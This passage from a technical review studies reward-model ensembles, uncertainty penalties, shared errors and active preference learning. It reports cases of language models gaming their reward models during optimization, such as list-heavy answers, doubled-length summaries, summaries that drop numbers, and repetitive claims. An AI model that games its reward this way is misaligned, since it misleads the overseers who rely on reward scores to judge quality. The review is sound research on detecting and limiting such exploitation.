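The offsets also don't change the value of information. If each model is equally likely to be right, choosing B gives 0.67 points on average, and someone who knew which model was right would get 1. Finding out which is right is therefore worth a third of a point with or without the offsets, even though they make the variance of B's score about sixty times as large.

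The variance of the offsets cancels only between responses to the same prompt. The queue for human review compared responses to different prompts, so this variance put the two birthday poems ahead of the dangerous answer.

### Giving the members a common zero

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the offsets during training by adding a term that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards opposite values. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective becomes

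$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to maximize, which would push the scores away from zero. The loss in *RewardUQ* has the sign right.) The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores and the centring term only on their sum. For a single pair, training can therefore bring the sum to zero without changing the difference.

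In the three-model example, centring would give A scores of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and B scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Both would have a variance of 0.22, and the penalty would select B. The birthday poems would score −1 and 1 under every model, so the models would no longer disagree about them.

*RewardUQ* calls centring crucial and often overlooked, but the evidence on how much it helps is less clear-cut. The paper searched for the best training settings for an ensemble of small heads on each of ten base models, and for three of them the best settings had no centring term. All three did keep another penalty on heads that move far from their starting values, which may also have limited the offsets.

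Centring acts only on the pairs in the training data, so the members' scores may still have different zero points on a new prompt. A system that compares several responses to one prompt can avoid this by subtracting each member's average score over those responses before combining the scores. However, a response's variance then depends on the responses it is compared with.

Reward models can also learn from ratings instead of comparisons. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on scores for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Training on ratings removes any arbitrary offset, because an offset would make the predicted rating wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues say that such models therefore need no adjustment before being combined. Lou and colleagues measure uncertainty as the largest gap between the scores of any two models in an ensemble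 of three, and filter out responses where the gap is wide. A wide gap can still be irrelevant to a choice between responses, since all three models might rate one answer a point above another but differ on whether both are poor or excellent.

### Disagreement that remains

If offsets explained all the disagreement in an ensemble, centring would leave nothing to penalise. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on their ten heads, using pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models. The typical variance of the scores for preferred responses was above 3.8 in each of four categories. They then subtracted each head's score for the rejected response from its score for the preferred one, which cancels any offset. The variance of these differences was also substantial.

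They conclude that the heads really disagree about preferences. This is right but incomplete, because heads can also agree on which response is better and disagree about the size of its lead. Leads of 2, 4 and 9 points have a large variance, but all favor the same response. That disagreement is irrelevant to best-of-n sampling with two candidates. It matters somewhat in reinforcement learning, because a larger lead shifts more probability towards the better response. A measure of decision-relevant disagreement would have to include how often the leading response changes from one head to another, and how much the wrong choice would lose by each head's scores.

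*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this. Zhang and colleagues use a single reward model and estimate a region of plausible values for its final layer. An ordinary variance penalty lowers each response's score separately, so two responses to the same prompt can be scored under different worst cases. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the one final layer in the region that is worst for the language model's behavior as a whole, and prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

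Their method also subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, calculated with the same final layer. They do this to keep the method from becoming too cautious, but it also cancels prompt offsets. If the first birthday poem were the reference, the second would lead by two points in every case, including the worst.

When both methods used the same estimate of uncertainty, judges preferred this method's summaries to those from a per-response penalty in 67% of comparisons and preferred the per-response penalty's summaries in 30%. For conversations, the figures were 36% and 24.5%, and the rest were ties. Much of the advantage on summaries may come from the high-quality reference answers, since the full method beat a version without them by 74% to 17%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the shared worst case contributes.

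### What the penalties achieved

The early evidence for penalties comes from a synthetic experiment. Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses and later served as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, once with the labels intact and once after flipping 25% of them to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The language model that produced the responses had 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

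In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, five-member ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Overoptimization did not occur in either case when responses were scored using the ensemble's minimum or a variance penalty, but it did occur with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Percentage gains in a reward model's score are hard to interpret because they depend on where the score's zero lies. The paper's win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, responses selected by an ensemble beat those selected by a single reward model 57.8% of the time using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty. In this setting, penalising disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the improvement from averaging.

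The penalty helped more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. With the smallest reward models, the ensemble mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single models and the variance penalty won 59%. With the largest (1.3 billion parameters), the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. These rates vary by three or four points depending on the single model used for comparison, but the penalty did better at both sizes. A larger effect in reinforcement learning makes sense, because training can keep moving the language model towards one reward model's errors, while best-of-n can only choose among responses the language model already produces.

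Pessimism alone did not stop overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues had to combine it with a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 and performed considerably worse as a result. In practice, the ensemble let the language model move further from its starting point before overoptimization began.

The experiment also shows that the penalty kept the language model close to responses on which the members agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by about two and a half times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. Coste and colleagues describe no centring term, so these variances may include offsets, though the offsets may have been small because the members all started from the same pretrained network.

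Agreement between reward models did not guarantee accuracy. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a model trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Training on the minimum score or the variance penalty stopped the repetition, but the two resulting models put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles away. Reward models this small probably cannot tell a correct distance from an incorrect one, so a wrong distance would not make their scores disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it for similar reasons, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members removes independent errors but leaves any bias the members share.

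Banerjee and colleagues instead used variance to strengthen the KL penalty wherever their ten heads disagreed. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the copies ended up worse than the model they started from, compared with 5% with the new method. The difference in average reward was not statistically significant. The method therefore made training more reliable, as a safeguard should. But it uses the variance of the raw scores, so it also holds the model back on prompts where the heads differ only in their offsets.

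### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

Most of these studies chose one way to estimate uncertainty and tested what it did for the language model. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared the estimates themselves. It covered four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that adjust every layer of the model
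- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the score changes over 20 tries
- a Bayesian linear head, a single final layer with a probability distribution over its weights

The comparison used three preference datasets and base models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its main score rewards a method for being confident when it ranks two responses correctly and penalises confidence in wrong rankings.

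The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Frozen models that had already been trained to judge responses, in this case on about 26 million preference pairs, gave much better results than frozen general-purpose language models, because a small head can only use distinctions that the frozen network already makes. Methods that adjust the whole network depended less on the starting model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their being more overconfident.

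For a developer, this suggests choosing a well-trained base model before worrying about the uncertainty formula. It does not show which method makes the best safeguard, because *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates on their own. On a fixed set of test pairs, every confident mistake counts equally. Reinforcement learning, however, can train a language model to produce more of the responses on which such mistakes occur, so a method with few confident mistakes on the test could still do badly if those few are easy to find.

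## Errors that every reward model shares

A penalty for disagreement within an ensemble misses any mistake that every member makes. Such mistakes are common because developers usually build the members from similar networks and train them on the same comparisons. If one model wrongly learns to reward a feature, the others are likely to reward it too.

### Different seeds, same exploits

In the best-known study of this problem, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an early Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built pretraining ensembles, whose five members came from different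 pretraining runs, and fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members all started from the same pretrained network.

The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. The largest predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. When a model chose a response, other models from its pretraining run also scored that response higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that models from the same run shared some errors.

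Pretraining ensembles therefore did better. In best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the mean of a pretraining ensemble beat the language model's ordinary summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have had some of the same faults. A second judge that was not trained on the comparisons also rated the ensembles higher, but it detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

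Several exploits survived even in the pretraining ensembles:

- Among answers from an assistant trained to be helpful, the share in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Lists were equally common among the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post.
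- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no numbers can't get one wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave outside their training data. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close comparisons of a familiar kind, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every model extended that preference to summaries much longer than any in the data.

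### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors survive averaging. In the simplest version of their model, the score that member $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_i(x) + c(x,y) + u_i(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_i$ is the member's prompt offset, $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is the error specific to that member. Unlike the offset, the shared error varies from response to response, so it can change which one has the highest average score.

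Suppose the shared and specific errors are independent and average zero over the responses to a prompt. For an ensemble of $K$ members without offsets, the variance of the error in the mean score, and the expected variance between the members' scores, are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

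The shared error is missing from the formula for disagreement, and adding members does nothing to reduce it. The two quantities add up to $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$, the error variance of a single member. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with the most disagreement therefore has the most accurate mean. Take two ensembles of five, in which every member has an error variance of 10:

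| | Mostly specific errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 1 | 9 |
| Variance of specific error | 9 | 1 |
| Error variance of the mean | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| Expected disagreement | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Effective number of members | 3.6 | 1.1 |

A variance penalty would be nine times as large for the ensemble with the more accurate mean. Within a single ensemble, disagreement can still show which responses have the largest errors specific to individual members. But a developer can't infer from rare disagreement that an ensemble is reliable.

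The last row of the table is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two members' errors, that number is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four members are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

A better formula for combining the scores might seem able to detect shared error, but Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

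$$q'(x,y) = q(x,y) + h(x,y), \qquad c'(x,y) = c(x,y) - h(x,y)$$

The sum $q' + c'$ equals $q + c$, so every member's score stays the same. Anything calculated from the scores, including their mean, variance and minimum, also stays the same, although the true quality of the responses has changed.

In the medicines example, suppose all three reward models score the careful answer 6 and the cheerful yes 9. These scores may be correct. Or the careful answer may deserve 9 and the cheerful yes 6, in which case every model scores the careful answer three points too low and the cheerful yes three points too high. The six scores would be the same in either case.

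This uncertainty is decision-relevant, although learning which model to trust would still have no value. If there is a 10% chance that the models share this error, choosing the cheerful yes is worth 8.7 points on average. Someone who knew the true quality of each answer would always get 9, so that knowledge is worth 0.3 points.

The proof leaves a developer with two options. One is to assume something about the structure of the errors, which helps only if the assumption is true. The other is to use evidence from outside the ensemble.

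### How search amplifies shared error

Afrin and Shihab also put a limit on how much best-of-n sampling can exploit errors in the mean score. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the errors in the ensemble's mean score for $n$ responses, without offsets. Assume that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$ (the technical condition is called sub-Gaussian). Then for any $t > 0$,

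$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_j}\big] \le \frac{\log n}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The first step works because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j z_j\big] \le \sqrt{2 v \log n}$$

The selected response can't be overrated by more than the largest error, so its expected overrating is at most the expected largest error. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the $n$ responses is at most twice the expected largest error, because the selected response may be overrated and the best one underrated.

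The bound grows slowly with the number of responses because it depends on the square root of that number's logarithm. With $v = 1$, the bound is 2.6 points for 32 responses and 3.7 for 1,024. Adding members to the ensemble also has a limited effect. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members only halves $v$, which lowers the bound by 29%. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises it by 41%, which exactly cancels that reduction.

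These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of responses, with Gaussian errors and 50,000 prompts each. The average overrating was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality at most 12%. The guarantee also assumes the errors stay equally well behaved throughout the search, which may not hold in reinforcement learning.

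According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, if a language model reaches the optimum for its reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an error in the reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, a response that every reward model overrates by three points becomes about 20 times as likely as it should be, compared with a correctly rated response. At $\beta = 0.5$, it becomes about 400 times as likely.

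### How many opinions a panel contains

Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa (an older Microsoft network), one on Google's Gemma and one on Mistral. With 32 responses per prompt, the panel overrated its chosen response 33% to 46% less than a single reward model did, depending on which language model wrote the responses. But the quality lost by not choosing the best available response fell by only 10% to 16%. The panel therefore corrected the selected response's score more than it improved the selection.

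The estimate of 1.5 is itself uncertain, because Afrin and Shihab didn't know the true quality of these responses and used a separate reward model's scores instead. Random errors in that model look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, which would make the effective number too low. Any faults it shared with the panel would cancel out, and the estimate would then be too high.

In a second experiment, five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. At least one attempt was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the mean score found a correct attempt for 12 of those 44, selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty found one for 13, and using the best single reward model found one for 9. None of the six rules tested was reliably better than the mean.

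These tests are small. The language model that wrote the attempts had only 360 million parameters, and 3% of its attempts were correct, so one lucky choice could make one rule score higher than another. Any advantage over the mean was too small to detect, but the experiment can't show that all the rules are equally good.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested much stronger models, though newer ones have since replaced several of them. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent models.

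The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating judges' error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges. On RewardBench, where the judges chose between two responses, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent models and did worse than its best member.

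The nine models were more often right when they all agreed, but not always. They gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). When they disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Sending every disputed item to a person would therefore have caught about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but the person would have had to review 68% of the items. Nobody had searched for items that would fool all nine models, whereas optimization does search for such items.

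Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Choosing models from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers. Different pretraining seeds helped Eisenstein's ensembles because the alternative was five models built on one pretrained network. A difference in developer is weaker evidence of independence, perhaps because developers train on much of the same text.

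A mix of model families also failed to prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). A language model learned to solve mathematics problems, with the average judgement of four models from different families as its reward. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

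### Training members to disagree

A developer can train the members of an ensemble to differ, rather than hoping that different seeds or developers will produce different errors. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) did this for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Suppose every cow in a set of training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can classify all the photos correctly using only the background, and every member of an ordinary ensemble may do so.

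Their method trains one network with several heads. Each head has to label the training photos correctly. The heads also see unlabelled photos of the kind the system will meet in use, such as cows in a desert, and their predictions on these have to be statistically independent. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

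where $\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is head $i$'s error on the labelled photos and $\hat y_i$ is its prediction on an unlabelled one. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which is zero when they are independent. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photo the same label. Lee and colleagues chose independence over outright opposition because a head that always contradicts another can do so by using the same feature in reverse.

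A person then labels a few of the photos on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of them right. These labels have a high value of information because they determine which head the system uses.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photos in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird during training, and measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two ordinary networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. Using labels to choose between heads trained to differ gave 82.4%, so the labels were useful only when there was a good head to choose.

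The equivalent for reward models would be to train on data in which accurate answers are usually longer, and get one head that rewards long answers and another that rewards accurate ones. The results for bird photos don't show that this would work. The loss doesn't distinguish features that matter from arbitrary ones, so the heads could score punctuation differently and still both overrate lists.

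Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose the right labels for two new cases are yes and yes. Three heads might answer yes-no, no-yes and no-no. No two heads agree on more than one case, yet none gets both right. More generally, for any number of cases, a set of nearly twice as many heads as cases can be this diverse while no head does better than chance.

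In practice the heads did better than this, because networks find some features much more easily than others. The features they found depended on choices outside the method. In the experiments of Benoit and colleagues, changing how often the misleading feature matched the right answer in the unlabelled data lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points. On the bird photos, one version of the method scored 57.1% with either two or five heads.

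Forced diversity is therefore most likely to find a harmful feature when the network can easily represent an alternative and the unlabelled cases include some where the two give different results. If a reward model overrates lists, those cases need to include bad answers in list form and good answers in plain prose. Outputs from a heavily optimized language model would be a natural source, since they contain whatever exploit the language model has found.

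Penalizing responses on which the heads disagree would be riskier than using labels to choose between the heads. When the heads disagree over arbitrary features, the penalty would lower the scores of harmless responses, adding decision-irrelevant uncertainty to a safeguard that already has too much of it.

### Checks from outside the ensemble

A check from outside the ensemble can reveal shared error, but the check has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single check adds the same amount to the apparent shared error and leaves the disagreement between members unchanged. Their solution is to use two checks, $\tilde q_1$ and $\tilde q_2$, whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. For an ensemble with mean score $\bar r$ and no offsets,

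$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar r - \tilde q_1,\; \bar r - \tilde q_2\big) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar r - q)$$

The noise in each check appears in only one of the two differences, so it adds nothing to their covariance. The covariance therefore equals the variance of the ensemble's real error, including the part its members share.

Suitable pairs of checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that might serve as checks. On mathematics problems, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so responses that scored higher on one model tended to score lower on the other. Developers most need reward models for open-ended prompts, because a program can't simply check the answer.

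Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-check method into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the errors that search can exploit. They tested it on mathematics problems, using the correct answer as one check and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations they tried, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the range of the scoring scale already implied. They would have needed about 100,000 pairs to get an informative result.

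Human judgement is a less precise check, but it probably shares fewer errors with the models. Kohli estimates that panels of people contain about twice as many independent opinions as the panel of language models. Kohli simulates the human panels by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 available, so the estimate does not account for any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes on many items.

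### Data of a different kind

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. A coin tossed at one place is always fair, while a coin tossed at a second place always lands the same way, but nobody knows which. All the training data come from the first place, and the task is to predict a toss at the second.

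A million more tosses at the first place would not help, while one toss at the second would settle the question. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a sample-reducible part, which more data of the same kind can remove, and a mechanism-reducible part, which only data from a different source can remove. A developer can't determine from a single uncertainty estimate which kind of data to collect.

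Disagreement between models can miss the second kind. Young trained eight small neural networks on a version of the coin problem in which the second coin lands its usual way 90% of the time. Throughout training, knowledge of the coin would have removed 0.37 nats (a unit of information) of uncertainty. Disagreement between the networks put this figure at 0.23 early in training and 0.00035 by the end. The networks agreed because training had succeeded in teaching all eight to give the same even odds, even though none could predict how the coin would land.

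In this example each network at least gave even odds. Reward models can do worse, because they may all extrapolate to an unfamiliar response and give it a high score. This probably happened with the summaries that doubled in length. More comparisons between summaries of ordinary length would confirm that people slightly prefer the longer one, but would not show the length at which that preference stops.

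Real data seldom leave a region empty, but a very rare case can be almost as hard to learn about as a missing one. Young proves that ordinary data give almost no help until there are enough examples that the rare case is likely to be among them. If one comparison in 10,000 involves a summary twice the usual length, 1,000 ordinary comparisons have a 90% chance of including none. Ten comparisons chosen to include such summaries would give a developer far more evidence about whether people want them.

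## Choosing which preferences to ask people about

A developer who can't have people compare everything has to choose which comparisons to request. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022).

In active learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask during training. It scores each possible question with a formula called an acquisition function, asks the one with the highest score, updates its beliefs about the reward, and repeats. The natural score would be the value of information, but calculating it requires working out the best policy after every possible answer. This is usually too slow, so most learners use a measure of uncertainty instead.

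### Disagreement and information gain

The simplest measure counts votes. If a fraction $p$ of an ensemble's members predict that a person will prefer the first of two options, the disagreement is

$$p(1-p)$$

This is the variance of the vote, and it peaks at 0.25 when the members split evenly. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared it with information gain, the measure that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed for robots:

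$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $q$ the answer, $w$ the parameters of the reward, and $H$ the entropy. The first term measures uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's reward were known exactly, because people hesitate between options they like equally. Information gain is therefore high when the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. An older rule, volume removal, lacks this property. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest score to a question whose options are identical. In practice, it can select questions with nearly identical options, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

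Both measures depend only on predicted preferences, so they ignore prompt offsets and are zero for the two birthday poems.

But both measures can still pay for answers that change no behavior. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only four steps. Both of the routes that might be best pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one leads to an apple and the other to some corn. Suppose an ensemble splits evenly on whether the person prefers cherries to pears, while 80% of its members predict a preference for apples over corn. If the person always answers correctly, the scores are:

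| Question | Disagreement | Information gain | Could change the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry or pear? | 0.25 | 1 bit | No |
| Apple or corn? | 0.16 | 0.72 bits | Yes |

Either measure selects the question about cherries and pears, although the robot will bring the cherry and leave the pear whatever the person says.

A cruder measure can stop a learner from learning anything. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that ask an expert to demonstrate a task from a chosen starting point. Under one earlier rule, the learner chooses the starting point where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In a grid world with a jail cell that nobody can leave, every action in the cell is equally useless, so the expert's choice there is as unpredictable as possible, and the learner keeps asking for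 demonstrations from the cell.

### Asking about the decision

Maximum regret, a rule from Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, scores questions by how costly a mistake would be. A robot's path has a cost $c$, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to other cars, and the robot has to learn the user's weights. Let $P$ be the cheapest path under weights $w^P$, and $Q$ the cheapest under $w^Q$. The regret of choosing $P$ when $w^Q$ is true is

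$$r(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{c(Q, w^Q)}$$

so a value of 1 means no loss and a value of 2 means that the path costs twice what it should. The robot samples many possible weights, finds the best path for each, and calculates the regret in both directions for every pair. It multiplies the sum by the probability of both sets of weights, then shows the user the two paths with the highest result. Different weights that lead to the same path involve no loss, so the robot has little reason to ask about them.

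Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret rule with an information-gain rule, using simulated users. In one task, a robot crossed a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. The two rules gave equally poor estimates of the weights. But with maximum regret, the robot found the user's best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while with information gain its paths were still about 15% worse than the best one on average after eight. In a simpler driving task with four features, the two rules produced equally good paths.

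The paths also predicted later performance better than the weights did. In the driving task, the extra cost of a learned path correlated at 0.92 with the extra cost in new traffic situations, while the error in the weights correlated at only 0.28. Neither measure predicted later performance in the task with 18 areas, because people can infer little about the areas on one route from knowing which areas matter on another.

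The method of Lindner and colleagues separates choosing the decision from choosing the question. The learner draws several reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each, which gives it a set of policies that might be best. It then finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question that tells it most about that difference:

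$$(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi')\big), \qquad Q^* = \arg\max_Q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, q \mid Q\big)$$

Here $\hat G(\pi)$ is the learner's belief about the total reward of policy $\pi$. In the food example, the difference is the value of the apple minus the value of the corn. The cherry is on both routes, so its value cancels, as a prompt offset does, and the robot can ask for two ratings instead of four.

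In one test, two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal after 20 questions about the reward. The regret, here the reward lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward, was:

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

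Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the reward was no better than choosing them at random. The improvement took about 40 hours of computing per run, though, compared with two or three for the other rules. On a set of standard robot-control tasks with neural networks, the method did better on average but worse than random questions on a few of them. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward learned this way may not transfer to other environments, since the learner skips whatever doesn't matter in the current one.

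Some learners need to know how badly their policy could do, which an average doesn't tell them. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a robot that learns from demonstrations and can ask for more. It samples reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far and finds the best policy $\pi$ for the most probable one. For each starting state $s$ and each sampled reward $R$, it calculates the loss

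$$L(s,R) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy under $R$ and $V_R^{\pi}$ the value of the robot's own. It sorts the losses for each state and takes a high percentile, usually the 95th, which is the value at risk. The robot asks for a demonstration in the state where this is highest, and stops asking once it is below a chosen limit everywhere.

This gives the user a meaningful point to stop. When a simulated robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table, the value at risk stayed above the robot's actual worst error. In a grid world built to contain few informative states, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to make the worst-case loss small, but the method's advantage was slight when most states were informative.

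Bajgar and colleagues point out that a high loss from one starting state may come from a choice the robot makes much later, and that a demonstration at that later point would teach it more. Their own rule classes each action as no better than the robot's choice, slightly better or clearly better. The robot then asks for the demonstration it would learn most from about which category each action belongs in.

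### Learning the reward up to equivalent behavior

Two reward functions are behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same behavior in whatever respect the designer cares about, such as the ranking of possible actions. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify the respect that matters, with a function $f(R_w, R_{w'})$ that is higher when two rewards are more alike. The learner then asks

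$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \mid Q, q}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are two independent draws from the beliefs the learner would have after answer $q$. Nobody knows the true reward, so each draw stands in for it in turn. If all the rewards that remain plausible lead to the same behavior, there is nothing left to ask, even if their parameters differ widely.

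Working out new beliefs for every possible answer would be slow, so Ellis and colleagues rewrite the score as

$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big]}$$

This calculation uses only the learner's current beliefs. For each answer, it gives a pair of rewards more weight the more strongly both predict that answer. Information gain is the special case where $f$ is the logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the parameters themselves.

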